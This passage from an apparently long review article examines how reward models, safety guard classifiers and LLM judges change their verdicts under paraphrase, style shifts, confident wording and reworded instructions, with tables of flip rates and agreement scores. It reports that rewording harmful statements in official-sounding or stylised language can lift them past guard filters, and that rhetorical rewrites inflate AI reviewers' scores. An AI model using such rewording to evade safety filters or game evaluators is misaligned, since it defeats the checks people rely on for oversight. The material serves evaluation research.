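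Although these models were trained recently, both Gemma 2 and the preference data date from 2024. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for newer designs. Its reward model, built on Qwen3-8B, lists the differences between two responses and marks which differences matter before choosing a response. It averaged 76.1% accuracy on RM-Bench, compared with 74.4% for the best of the other generative reward models in the paper's comparison. The leading models in the original 2024 tests averaged about 70%.

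The improvement is real but hard to interpret without separate figures for the hard comparisons. An average of 76% could come from accuracies of 92%, 80% and 56%, in which case elaborate wrong answers would still score higher almost half the time. Wang and colleagues also mention a series of small reward models, trained on 26 million carefully selected pairs, that is the most resistant so far to length and formatting on RM-Bench. Another study they cite still found a bias towards length in recent models. None of these results measures how the newer models respond to plain paraphrases like those in reWordBench, which leave both responses in roughly the same style.

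### Flip rates in guard models

The main evidence on guard models comes from Pinneri and Louizos, who tested two sizes each of Meta's LLaMA Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma, all from 2024. They used prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated statements about minority groups. A small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the original responses, paraphrased them and checked the paraphrases. Unlike reWordBench, this experiment reworded only the responses, not the prompts.

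They sorted the original responses into three bins by safety score: confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25), ambiguous (between 0.25 and 0.75) and confidently safe (0.75 to 1). In each bin, they measured the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase changed the label. They then repeated the test with rewrites in four exaggerated styles: Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk. The last column of the table shows the flip rate for confidently safe responses in this second test.

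| Guard model | Unsafe bin | Ambiguous bin | Safe bin | Safe bin, exaggerated styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 3 1B | 75.00% | 76.92% | 0.80% | 13.26% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 8B | 50.00% | 83.33% | 0.25% | 6.47% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.71% | 48.58% | 0.77% | 49.44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.00% | 23.55% | 0.06% | 18.90% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.12% | 51.35% | 0.49% | 11.52% |
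| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.90% | 50.00% | 0.58% | 9.69% |

Flips in the ambiguous bin are unsurprising, because its scores are close to the cut-off. Flips in the unsafe bin look much worse, because a response there has to gain more than 0.25 to pass the filter. For the 8B version of LLaMA Guard, half of the responses in that bin had a paraphrase that passed.

That half may amount to very few responses. Pinneri and Louizos don't report how many were in each bin, but percentages such as 50.00, 75.00 and 83.33 are typical of small counts. For all responses that the 8B LLaMA Guard scored below 0.5, they give a flip rate of 59.09%, which requires at least 22 responses, 13 of them flipped. If those were the actual counts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 39% to 77%. The safe bins must be large, because a flip rate of 0.06% for the 8B Granite Guardian is possible only with more than 1,500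 responses in the bin.

The study's summary figure is also misleading because it gives the three bins equal weight even though they differ in size. The resulting 44.5% for the 8B LLaMA Guard is not the share of responses whose labels flipped. Suppose the model had scored 1,500 responses, with 22 of them below 0.5. If 13 of the 22 flipped, along with 0.54% of the rest (the reported rate for scores of 0.5 or more), there would be 21 flips, or 1.4% of the responses. That low overall rate wouldn't reassure a developer, since the filter's purpose is to catch the few unsafe responses.

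Some of the flips in the unsafe bin may have corrected mistakes. When a model rates nearly everything safe, the few responses with very low scores probably include harmless ones that contain a suspicious phrase. A paraphrase is likely to drop the phrase and raise the score. Such a flip still shows that the model is sensitive to wording, but the error was in the original score. To separate these cases from harmful responses that the model rated safe after paraphrasing, someone would have to label the responses by hand.

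Pinneri and Louizos give examples of harmful responses disguised by rewording. LLaMA Guard 8B gave a safety score of 0.26 to a statement that people with mental disabilities should be secluded from society. A version in official-sounding language, which recommended separating them "for their own protection", scored 0.87. The proposal was the same, so this is a clear failure. Another example is more debatable. A statement that certain people were required to return to "their respective national jurisdictions" scored 0.50, while "They should go back to their own country" scored 0.02. The blunter sentence is a familiar insult, and a good safety filter might well rate it lower.

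The exaggerated styles raised the flip rates for confidently safe responses from below 1% to between 6% and 49%. Chatbots rarely use styles like pirate speech unless a user asks, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use. But they show that the low rates for ordinary paraphrases depend on how mild those paraphrases were. Qwen was instructed to keep the original tone, and a small model asked to do that will often change only a few words.

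Some of these models would be poor filters even if their labels were stable. On BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels, the two ShieldGemma models labeled about 48% of responses correctly, compared with about 80% for the Granite Guardian models. Yet the smaller ShieldGemma had a lower flip rate in the safe bin than the smaller Granite Guardian.

A separate test used the hand-checked list of refusals to avoid Qwen's mistakes. It placed nineteen rewordings, such as "Hmm, let's talk about something else!", after many different user requests. All nineteen are harmless, and LLaMA Guard 8B gave them average safety scores between 0.96 and 1.00. But for twelve of them, the score differed from that of the original refusal by more than 0.9 after at least one request. The largest difference was 0.988, for the suggestion to talk about something else. Since the original refusal almost always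 scored close to 1, the model must have rated that suggestion as almost certainly unsafe at least once.

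## Experiments on prompted judges grading answers, essays and papers

Prompted judges are harder to test than reward models and guard models because their scores vary more between identical runs. If a score changes after a paraphrase, the cause may be this variation or a change in the quality of the writing, rather than sensitivity to wording that shouldn't affect the score.

### Paraphrased student essays

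Dev and colleagues at the American research organization RAND released their Judge Reliability Harness as open-source software in March 2026 and used it to test four judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The judges graded student essays from the PERSUADE collection on a scale of 1 to 6, and gave mostly yes-or-no verdicts on chatbot responses from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and FORTRESS. GPT-4o-mini wrote altered versions of these texts, which Gemini 3 Pro and then a person checked.

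The table shows how often the judges gave the expected grade, averaged over all four.

| Version of the text | Student essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 37.5% | 68% | 83% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 72% | 57.5% |
| Layout changed (three tests) | 35%, 52.5%, 40% | 62%, 55%, 50% | 72.5%, 82.5%, 80% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 77% | 65% |
| Shorter version | 47.5% | not reported | 72.5% |
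| Rewritten to reverse the verdict | not tested | 63% | 50% |

Dev and colleagues' detailed results don't support their claim that the judges held up most consistently on paraphrase. Paraphrase was the mildest alteration for the essays, but for FORTRESS it was the harshest of those meant to preserve meaning. They also report a low point of 40% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on paraphrased essays, but the lowest result for any judge on that test was 50%. The lowest result on paraphrased FORTRESS responses was 40%. Gemini's lowest result on any essay test was also 40%, but it came from a layout change on which all four judges scored 40%.

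Even if the 40% figure is correct, it is weak evidence about the effect of paraphrase. Each essay test had only ten essays, and 4 successes out of 10 give a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 69%. The tests also count only exact matches, so giving a 4 instead of a 5 is scored the same as giving a 1 instead of a 6.

The harness also compares the judge's grade for the paraphrase with the dataset's grade for the original essay, not with the judge's own grade for the original. Suppose an essay's grade in the dataset is 4, and a judge gives both the original and its paraphrase a 5. The paraphrase counts as a failure even though the judge's grade did not change. If the judge gives the original a 5 and the paraphrase a 4, the paraphrase counts as a success.

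The judges gave the expected grade to only 37.5% of the unchanged copies, compared with 60% of the paraphrases. Paraphrasing is unlikely to have made the judges more accurate. The harness draws its own sample of texts to copy, so the essays may have differed, and with only ten essays, chance could produce a gap like this. The judges missed the expected grade on 40% of the paraphrases, but this isn't evidence that paraphrasing changed their grading, since they missed it more often on the unchanged copies.

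The size of the errors is more worrying than the match rate. Gemini's grades were off by an average of 1.2 points on paraphrased essays, compared with 0.4 on unchanged copies. It matched the expected grade on at least half of the paraphrases, so its grades on the rest must have been off by at least 2.4 points on average. The paraphrasing may explain such large misses on a six-level scale. The essays come from students in grades 6 to 12, and PERSUADE grades them for writing quality. When GPT-4o-mini rewords a weak essay, it will tend to fix the spelling and sentences too. A judge that then gives a higher grade is correct, and the expected grade no longer fits the essay. This would be the likely cause if most of the large misses were upward, but Dev and colleagues report only the size of the errors, not their direction.

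The clearest sign of a real paraphrase effect comes from FORTRESS, where accuracy was 26 points lower on paraphrases than on unchanged copies. On HarmBench, judges did slightly better on paraphrases than on unchanged copies, and worse on copies with layout changes. The HarmBench results support Dev and colleagues' conclusion that layout affects judges more than rewording does, but the FORTRESS results suggest the opposite. On the essays, judges did not do clearly worse with either kind of change than with none.

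The judges also missed many changes that should have altered their verdicts. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote responses to reverse the correct verdict, the judges gave the new verdict only 50% of the time on FORTRESS and 63% on HarmBench. Some of these rewrites may have been faulty. In a related test with AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, a model edited records of an agent's work to make them violate the rubric, and people had to correct 14 of the 16 records by hand. On the corrected records, three judges caught 14 of the 16 violations, and Claude Opus 4.5, used in place of Sonnet, caught 11.

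### Style in safety verdicts

Safety judges can also let a harmful response through because of its style. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) studied several commonly used safety judges and found that small changes, such as a different style of response, changed the false negative rate (the share of harmful responses judged safe) by up to 0.24 on the same dataset. In the worst case, 24 more of every 100 harmful responses got through.

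The 0.24 figure comes from the most sensitive combination the team found, and a typical judge may react much less. Deliberate attacks misled the judges far more than changes of style did, and made some judges pass every harmful response. Both results matter to developers who measure how often attacks on a chatbot succeed, because a judge that misses harmful replies makes the chatbot look safer than it is.

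### Passages in search results

Grading search results is a narrower task, since the judge only has to decide how well a passage answers a query. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, gave this task to four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The passages came from two years of the TREC Deep Learning track, a public evaluation of search systems whose human assessors had graded each passage from 0 to 3. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the passages in the active voice, in the passive voice, as a summary and as an expanded version. Yu and colleagues kept only the rewrites that Gemini itself judged to have the same meaning as the original.

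The active and passive versions had nearly identical effects on the grades, so neither voice had a clear advantage. But both rewrites could have moved the grades away from those of the original passage, so their similar effects are only limited evidence that grades are invariant to rewording. For example, if Gemini tidied up the passage each time it changed the voice, both versions would have gained equally.

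Changing the length had a clearer effect. All four judges gave summaries lower grades than the original passages. Expanding a passage raised its grade if the original grade was low and sometimes lowered it if the original grade was high. Some of the lower grades could be correct, because a summary may leave out the detail that answers the query, and Gemini was checking its own work.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the judges' ratings depended on the query's own words. They added one sentence to the start of passages unrelated to a query. For the query "do goldfish grow", one sentence answered it without using either key word, saying that these orange cyprinids continue to increase in size. A second sentence mentioned "goldfish" and "grow" only as an example of word grouping. A third repeated the query.

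The sentence that answered the query usually received a 1 or a 2. Repeating the query, which adds no information, often received a 3, and the judge based on Gemma gave the top grade to most such passages. The judges based on Mistral and Qwen gave these passages high grades less often. The low grades for the real answer are partly fair, since few people know what a cyprinid is and the rest of the passage was irrelevant. But a judge that rewards the query's words will tend to give a lower grade to a faithful paraphrase that replaces them.

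These judges gave even the original passages a higher grade than the human assessors had in 45% to 67% of cases, depending on the model and the year. A larger model might rely less on matching words, but the experiment didn't include one.

### An essay scorer that mostly ignores style

One recent scoring system did much better. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a system that grades short written answers to a situational judgment test. The test describes a difficult situation, such as two friends disagreeing about how to lead a group project, and asks what someone should do. It assesses skills like collaboration, so spelling, grammar and vocabulary shouldn't affect the score. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 answers from 318 students and had the system grade them again on a scale of 1 to 5.

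| Change to the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| Sentence added naming the skill being tested | 3.09 |
| Sentence added retelling the situation | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence added about being respectful | 3.28 |
| 30% of characters wrong | 2.98 |
| 40% of characters wrong | 2.24 |
| Reworded at a third-grade reading level | 2.89 |
| Reworded at a first-year college reading level | 3.22 |
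| Paired with a question about the same skill | 2.38 |
| Paired with a question about a different skill | 1.69 |

Padding answers by retelling the situation made them 77% longer but barely changed the average score, and repeating the whole answer lowered it. Walsh and Ivan contrast this with an earlier Transformer-based scorer that gave repeated essays 0.93 points more on a scale from 1 to 6. Misspellings hardly affected scores until more than 30% of the characters were wrong. At that level, "spelling errors" can become "speloiVg errgprs", which many people would struggle to read.

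The reading-level test is the closest to a paraphrase, because it used GPT-5 mini to reword each answer in a way meant to keep its meaning. The average score rose by 0.33 points over a range of ten grade levels. The simplest versions were 12 words shorter than the originals, so they may have lost some content, but the most sophisticated versions were also shorter and still scored higher than the originals. The system therefore seems to score sophisticated prose slightly higher, though this effect is small compared with its response to answers that don't fit the question.

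Its design offers a plausible explanation. Most prompted judges read a text and pick a grade for it. In this system, a GPT-5-series model looks for particular features in the answer, such as a proposal for resolving the conflict, and a separate regression model combines them into a score. In the simplest version of such a model,

s = b₀ + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + … + bₖfₖ,

where each f measures one feature and each b is its weight. A change of wording can affect the score s only if it changes the language model's finding on at least one feature. The company behind the test fitted the regression to 26,571 answers that trained people had graded for the skills in question, so a feature that mainly reflected good prose would have received little weight unless those people had rewarded good prose too.

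The wrong-question results fit this account. The system checks for the same features on every question about a skill, and answers kept more of their score when moved to another question about the same skill than when moved to a question about a different skill.

The explanation is untested, because Walsh and Ivan didn't have the same language model grade the answers directly. The model's ability, the shortness of the answers (54 words on average) or the clear separation between skill and style could explain some of the steadiness. The design is also vulnerable to memorized sentences, which can supply a feature the system checks for. The stock sentence about being respectful raised the average score by 0.17 and narrowed the spread of scores, so weak answers probably gained the most.

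Walsh and Ivan report average changes, in which rises and falls cancel out, so individual scores could have moved by more than the averages. The average went up to 3.21 when 10% of characters were wrong. Random typing errors can't have improved the answers, so differences of about 0.1 in the table may be noise. Both researchers work for the company that administers the test, and they studied only one system.

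### Confident and hedged versions of a paper

Scientific papers are a harder case, because reviewers judge how well the evidence supports what the authors claim. In *Style over Substance?* (October 2026), Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues took 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, half of which had been accepted. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in four ways. One version imitated the English of native speakers and another that of non-native speakers, without adding grammatical errors. The other two made the authors sound more confident, mainly through boosters such as "clearly", or less confident, mainly through hedges such as "may". Six models then reviewed every version separately and gave it an overall rating from 1 to 10.

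The native and non-native versions received almost the same average ratings, and none of the six LLM reviewers significantly preferred either. Four of the six gave the native version slightly better marks for clarity, but their marks for soundness and evidence hardly changed. To check that their test could detect a preference, the researchers also told the reviewers to give style substantial weight. GPT-5.5 then rated the native version higher 6.8 times as often as the non-native one.

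Confidence had a much larger effect. The table shows each version's average rating and the share of papers for which it scored higher. The remaining papers were ties.

| Reviewer | Confident version higher | Hedged version higher | Average: original | Average: confident | Average: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
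| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

All six reviewers preferred the confident versions to the hedged ones, mostly because they penalized hedging. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hedged versions 13.6, so the hedged versions differed much more from the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the confident versions significantly above the originals.

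Claude and Gemini rated the originals significantly above both rewrites. With Gemini, the drop from the original to the confident version was more than twice the gap between the two rewrites. The rewrites may have scored lower because Opus was instructed to delete every reference to an appendix, which left the papers without pointers to extra proofs and experiments. The deletion applied to both versions, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between confident and hedged papers.

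Macharla Vasu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of hedges and boosters by using a program to insert or remove them. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the ratings from all three reviewers tested, while removing boosters made a significant difference only with Claude. Oddly, adding boosters to the hedged versions also lowered the ratings. The program inserted words from a list, and a sentence that is both heavily hedged and emphatic can sound confused. If clumsy wording explains that result, it could also explain part of the drop from adding hedges.

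Ratings also vary between identical runs. This noise should change decisions about equally often in each direction, so the direction of the changes is more informative than their number. Claude would have accepted only the native version of 7.5% of the papers and only the non-native version of 8.5%, so its decision differed between versions for about one paper in six, although it favored neither version overall. With the confidence rewrites, it would have accepted only the confident version of 21.0% and only the hedged version of 2.8%, a gap of 18 points that is far too large to be noise.

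Claude's ratings of the original papers were nonetheless closer to the average human rating than a typical human reviewer's were (0.882 versus 0.835, where 1 is perfect agreement). This close agreement on the original papers did not predict how strongly Claude would react to hedges.

### Stronger claims are not paraphrases

The confident and hedged versions aren't strict paraphrases. In one example from the study, the confident version turns a requirement that a rewrite "should preserve" a paper's content into a claim that it "preserves" the content. Another confident version adds the word "invariably". Chen and colleagues treated deleting a hedge as a change of meaning that should affect a judge's assessment, whereas this study used the same kind of edit to test whether the assessment stays the same.

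All six reviewers gave the confident versions higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence, even though the experiments and numbers were the same in both versions. This is a fault, because the reviewers treated confident wording as a sign of better science. Removing a hedge should affect a rating of overclaiming, but it should have much less effect on a rating of the evidence. If the change made an unsupported claim stronger, the rating should have gone down.

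*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) lets us compare the effects of changing a paper's claims with those of changing its sentences. The researchers chose 120 ICLR submissions with a wide range of human ratings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrote every paper along six dimensions, once in each direction, and five models reviewed the rewritten versions. The table gives the average change in score from the original on a 10-point scale.

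| What the rewrite changed | Stronger or more elaborate version | Weaker or plainer version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favorable evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical register | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Vocabulary and sentence structure | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

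The three largest gaps come from rewrites that change what the paper claims or which results it puts forward. Rewrites of vocabulary and sentence structure, which are the closest to true paraphrases, made almost no difference on average. The other two studies similarly found small effects for native versus non-native English and for reading level. Evaluations of individual papers could still have changed, but there is little sign that these reviewers consistently reward sophisticated sentences.

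The two groups overlap somewhat. Li and colleagues told the rewriting models to preserve the methods, values and findings, but didn't require each sentence to keep its meaning. Their automatic checks covered elements such as citations, equations and code, and the models could also revise captions and tables. So a rewrite meant to change only vocabulary may have altered a claim, and one that broadened claims will also have changed vocabulary.

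The gain from applying all six stronger versions at once depended on which model did the rewriting. Under the standard instructions, the average rating rose by 0.29 when Opus rewrote the papers but by only 0.02 when GPT-5.5 did. Under a stricter prompt, with instructions not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment, ratings were 1.36 points lower on average, but the reviewers were about as sensitive to the rewrites as before.

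Authors who want a higher rating can keep trying different wordings, and an average over rewrites is a poor guide to how much they could gain. Li and colleagues cite several 2026 studies of such searches. In one, Kaneko looks for paraphrases of an abstract that raise its score. In another, Yang and colleagues learn which style changes a particular judge rewards. In one of their test cases, the judge scores reviews, so a reviewer's report can also score better after a change of style.

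### Why low ratings rose and high ratings fell

Li and colleagues also found that low ratings tended to rise after a paper was rewritten and high ratings tended to fall, whether the rewrite strengthened the paper or weakened it. For instance, among papers that GPT-5.5 had originally rated from 1 to 3, its own rewrites raised its rating by 0.58 when they made the novelty claims more assertive and by 0.50 when they made the claims more cautious.

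Regression to the mean can produce this pattern even if the rewrites do nothing. A very low rating often comes from a paper that is weak and was also unlucky in that particular review. The next review of the paper is unlikely to be as unlucky, so its rating tends to rise. Very high ratings fall for the opposite reason. Let x be a paper's first rating, μ the average rating of all papers, σ² the variance of the first ratings and σₙ² the part of that variance due to run-to-run noise. If someone submits the same paper again, the expected change is about

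−(σₙ²/σ²)(x − μ).

Suppose the average rating is 6, the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, and noise has a standard deviation of 0.75. Noise then makes up a quarter of the variance. With no change to the text, a paper first rated 3 would gain 0.75 points on average in a second review, and one first rated 9 would lose 0.75.

If regression to the mean explains the pattern, it should nearly vanish when the papers are sorted by human ratings, which don't share the AI reviewer's random errors. The table shows the average changes after the combined rewrites, first with the papers sorted by the AI reviewer's rating and then with them sorted by the human rating.

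| Original rating | Change, sorted by AI rating | Change, sorted by human rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | +1.42 | +0.28 |
| 4–5 | +0.51 | +0.23 |
| 6–7 | +0.19 | +0.10 |
| 8–10 | −0.88 | +0.20 |

When papers are grouped by human ratings, the large rise in scores for the lowest group shrinks to 0.28 and the fall for the highest group disappears, though the highest group contains fewer than five papers. This is strong evidence that regression to the mean accounts for much of the pattern. It means that the rewrites don't raise weak papers' scores much or lower good papers' scores, at least when people judge which papers are weak or good.

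The limits of the scale and small samples probably also contribute. A rating of 1 can only rise and a 10 can only fall. Some of the averages rest on very few papers, yet the +1.42 gives equal weight to each combination of reviewer, rewriter and instructions, including one with a 6-point gain from fewer than five papers. Li and colleagues themselves mention regression and the limits of the scale as partial explanations.

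Regression to the mean leaves the effect of rhetoric intact, because the stronger and weaker versions of a paper start from the same original rating and regress by about the same amount. Among papers that GPT-5 mini had rated from 8 to 10, the rating fell by 0.77 after GPT-5.5 made the novelty claims more assertive and by 1.81 after it made them more cautious, a difference of 1.04 points.

Some of the regression may itself be a sign that the reviewers are sensitive to wording. A paper can get a low first rating because of an unlucky run or because its particular phrasing happens to put the reviewer off. A second review of the same text replaces only the run. A rewrite replaces the phrasing as well, and the expected change becomes about

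−((σₙ² + σ_w²)/σ²)(x − μ),

where σ_w² is the variance due to phrasing. If σ_w is also 0.75 in the earlier example, a paper first rated 3 would gain 1.5 points after a neutral rewrite but only 0.75 after a second review of the original. Researchers could therefore estimate the effect of phrasing by reviewing every original twice and comparing the two slopes.

The search experiment has the same problem. Yu and colleagues sorted passages by the judge's original grades and found that expanding the passages raised many of the low grades and lowered some of the high ones. Part of that could come from regression to the mean and from the four-level scale, on which the lowest grade can only rise and the highest can only fall. Sorting by the human assessors' grades instead would show how much of the effect is due to length.

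## Experiments on rewording the judge's instructions

Unlike the experiments on essays, answers and papers, which changed the graded text, these experiments reword only the judge's instruction. A changed verdict therefore cannot result from a paraphraser tidying the text or dropping a detail. It may still be justified, because rewording the instruction may slightly change its meaning.

### When a new phrasing asks a different question

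The withdrawn first release of JudgeSense, by Bellibatlu and colleagues, counted some correct answers as inconsistent. Most of its fact-checking instructions used YES to mean that a text was accurate, but one asked whether the text contained factual errors. Given "Paris is the capital of France", a perfect judge would answer YES to the first kind of instruction and NO to the second, and the benchmark would record a changed verdict. The fault was noticeable because the rate of changed verdicts on such pairs was nearly the same for every judge. In the current version, YES has the same meaning in all the fact-checking instructions.

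Rewording an instruction can also change the criterion, which can be hard to notice. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, treat "Is the response understandable?" and "Is this response clear and easy to comprehend?" as equivalent. But a dense legal paragraph can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a judge could reasonably answer yes to the first question and no to the second. They acknowledge in an appendix that the second wording may be stricter. Their instructions for rating chatbot responses from 1 to 10 differ more. One tells the judge to assess accuracy and completeness, while another lists clarity, usefulness and suitability for the context, so a clearly written wrong answer deserves a lower rating under the first.

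Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, treat one model with two different rubrics as two different evaluators. In their example, a rubric that asks only for a helpful, factual and clear answer may let through a fluent reply that promises customers 60 days to return a purchase when the policy allows 30. They also paraphrased rubrics from six sources and compared a judge's scores before and after. Even for the most stable source, the average rank correlation was only 0.70 (1 would mean the responses always stayed in the same order). Some of the reordering is probably run-to-run noise, because rerunning the judge with nothing changed reversed its preference at least 13.9% of the time.

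### JudgeSense

The current version of JudgeSense covers twenty-five judges and 880 items in four tasks: 250 statements to check for accuracy, 250 summaries to score for coherence from 1 to 5, 250 pairs of passages to compare for relevance to a query, and 130 pairs of chatbot responses to choose between. Each item comes with two instructions from a set of five for its task. JudgeSense runs each instruction twice, which measures noise as well as the effect of wording. In the two comparison tasks, it also presents each pair in both orders.

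The Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is

JSS = (1/n) Σ δ(aᵢ, bᵢ),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the verdicts on item i under the two instructions, n is the number of items, and δ is 1 if the verdicts match and 0 if they don't. A JSS of 95% therefore means that rewording changed one verdict in twenty. An answer that the scoring program can't read counts as a mismatch.

The table gives the JSS of seven of the judges. The last column shows how often each judge repeated its coherence score when the instruction stayed the same.

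| Judge | Factuality | Coherence | Relevance | Preference | Coherence, same instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.6% | 84.0% | 98.2% | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.0% | 84.8% | 86.6% | 99.6% | 95.8% |
| Mistral Medium | 88.8% | 89.2% | 94.6% | 92.7% | 97.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.6% | 79.2% | 93.0% | 89.6% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.4% | 66.8% | 89.6% | 91.1% | 100% |
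| Llama 4 Scout | 89.2% | 64.4% | 83.8% | 84.6% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (0731) | 88.8% | 62.8% | 94.6% | 89.2% | 63.0% |

Rewording the instruction lowered each judge's agreement with itself, compared with repeating the same instruction, by an average of 18.1 percentage points on coherence, 5.7 on factuality, 4.5 on preference and 3.4 on relevance. Bellibatlu and colleagues had decided that an effect under 2 points would not matter in practice. Seven of the judges come from Alibaba, and related models may share the same weakness. After allowing for this, only the effects on coherence and factuality were clearly above 2 points.

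The large effect on coherence comes partly from its five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to change its answer. Merging scores of 1 to 3 into "low" and 4 and 5 into "high" reduced the effect from 18.1 points to 7.4, and most changes on the full scale were of a single point. Yes-or-no tasks, by contrast, can hide the effect of rewording. If rewording lowers a judge's probability of answering YES from 95% to 60%, the most probable answer is still YES, and the JSS doesn't change. The small effect on relevance could mean that judges are consistent when they compare passages, or that a choice between two answers is too coarse to show their uncertainty.

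Larger models weren't reliably less sensitive to rewording. Among three Qwen3 models, rewording lowered agreement on relevance by 3.2 points with 8 billion parameters, 0.4 with 14 billion and 3.6 with 32 billion. JudgeSense now covers twenty-five judges, and its results vary about as much between judges as between tasks. Its first release, which tested three judges made by one company, claimed that the choice of task matters more than the choice of judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues have withdrawn that claim, but summaries based on the first release may repeat it.

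These effects come from very mild rewordings, such as replacing "Choose the better response" with "pick the stronger response". Longer instructions can differ in more ways. The experiments included no OpenAI models.

### Why a noisy judge can look stable

Subtracting a judge's noise is sensible when the noise is low, but it can mislead when the noise is high. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence score for 62.8% of summaries when the instruction changed and for 63.0% when it didn't, a difference of 0.2 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 33.2 points. The subtraction makes DeepSeek look almost unaffected by rewording and Llama look very sensitive to it, even though DeepSeek's scores changed more often.

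The reason is in the arithmetic. Let pₖ be the probability that a judge gives verdict k to an item under the first instruction, and qₖ the probability under the second. Two runs match with probability Σpₖ² if both use the first instruction, Σqₖ² if both use the second, and Σpₖqₖ if they use one each. The expected difference for that item is therefore

Σpₖqₖ − ½(Σpₖ² + Σqₖ²) = −½ Σ(pₖ − qₖ)².

Suppose a judge with no noise always answers YES under the first instruction and always NO under the second. Its runs never match across instructions and always match within one, so the difference between the two match rates is −1. A noisy judge answers YES 60% of the time under the first instruction and 40% under the second. Its runs match 48% of the time across instructions and 52% within one, a difference of only −0.04. Rewording reversed the more probable verdict of both judges. The noisy judge's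 probability of answering YES changed a fifth as much, but its difference is only a twenty-fifth as large because the formula squares the change.

Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 a second time through an agent harness, software that sent the items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. The model's JSS on coherence fell from 79.2% to 56.0%, but its agreement on repeats fell further, from 99.8% to 68.4%. The measured effect of rewording, which is the gap between these two figures, therefore shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4, even though the verdicts had become less dependable.

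They therefore exclude a judge's result on a task from their averages if the judge agrees with itself on less than 90% of repeats, which removes 11 of 98 results. This helps, but noise still distorts results just above the cut-off. Among the remaining results on coherence, Gemini 3.7 Flash has the smallest drop in agreement from rewording, at 6.2 points, compared with 8.6 for Mistral Medium. Yet Mistral Medium kept its score more often when the instruction changed (89.2% versus 84.0%). Gemini's drop is smaller because it agreed with itself less often on repeats. Choosing a judge therefore requires looking at both rates as well as the difference between them.

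### Perfect scores for the wrong reason

The JSS doesn't take into account whether the judge's choices are correct. A judge that always chose the longer of two responses would score 100%, because rewording the instruction doesn't change which response is longer.

Checking accuracy identifies most such judges. JudgeSense balances the lengths of its chatbot responses, so always choosing the longer one would be right only 50.8% of the time, while 24 of the 25 judges reached at least 65%. The check is much weaker for coherence. A judge that gave every summary a 4 would match the human score 34.8% of the time, and the best real judge matched it only 45.2% of the time. Exact matching counts near misses as errors, but a high JSS on coherence is still poor evidence that a judge has assessed the summary well.

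### Prompt Lottery

Subasic and colleagues tested larger rewordings on older or smaller models. They took six families of instructions, such as to judge whether an answer is correct or a reply is interesting, and had Claude 3 Opus write four alternatives to each original. Five models applied all five wordings to 33 combinations of dataset and instruction family, drawn from 12 datasets, for a total of 825 conditions. People who compared the instructions in pairs rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average.

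The table shows Fleiss' κ, a version of κ for more than two sets of verdicts, here one set from each of the five wordings. The breakdown covers five of the six families and splits dialogue quality into four questions.

| What the judge assessed | Scale | Average κ | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue: understandable | yes/no | 0.31 | 0.15–0.60 |
| Dialogue: interesting | yes/no | 0.39 | 0.15–0.55 |
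| Dialogue: specific | yes/no | 0.39 | 0.23–0.55 |
| Dialogue: overall quality | yes/no | 0.26 | 0.16–0.41 |
| Answer is correct | 1–5 | 0.47 | 0.20–0.85 |
| Answer is supported by evidence | 1–5 | 0.69 | 0.55–0.90 |
| General response quality | 1–10 | 0.28 | 0.20–0.42 |
| Same content as a reference | 1–5 | 0.39 | 0.23–0.54 |

When Subasic and colleagues ran identical instructions five times, agreement (κ) was 0.89, so random variation between runs explains little of the instability. Instructions that compare an answer with evidence or a known solution gave the steadiest results. Ratings of general response quality were among the least steady, but the five instructions for that task, unlike the others, name different criteria, so some of the changes in rating may be correct. The values in the table average 0.40, but the paper's headline figure is 0.24, and the researchers don't explain the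 difference.

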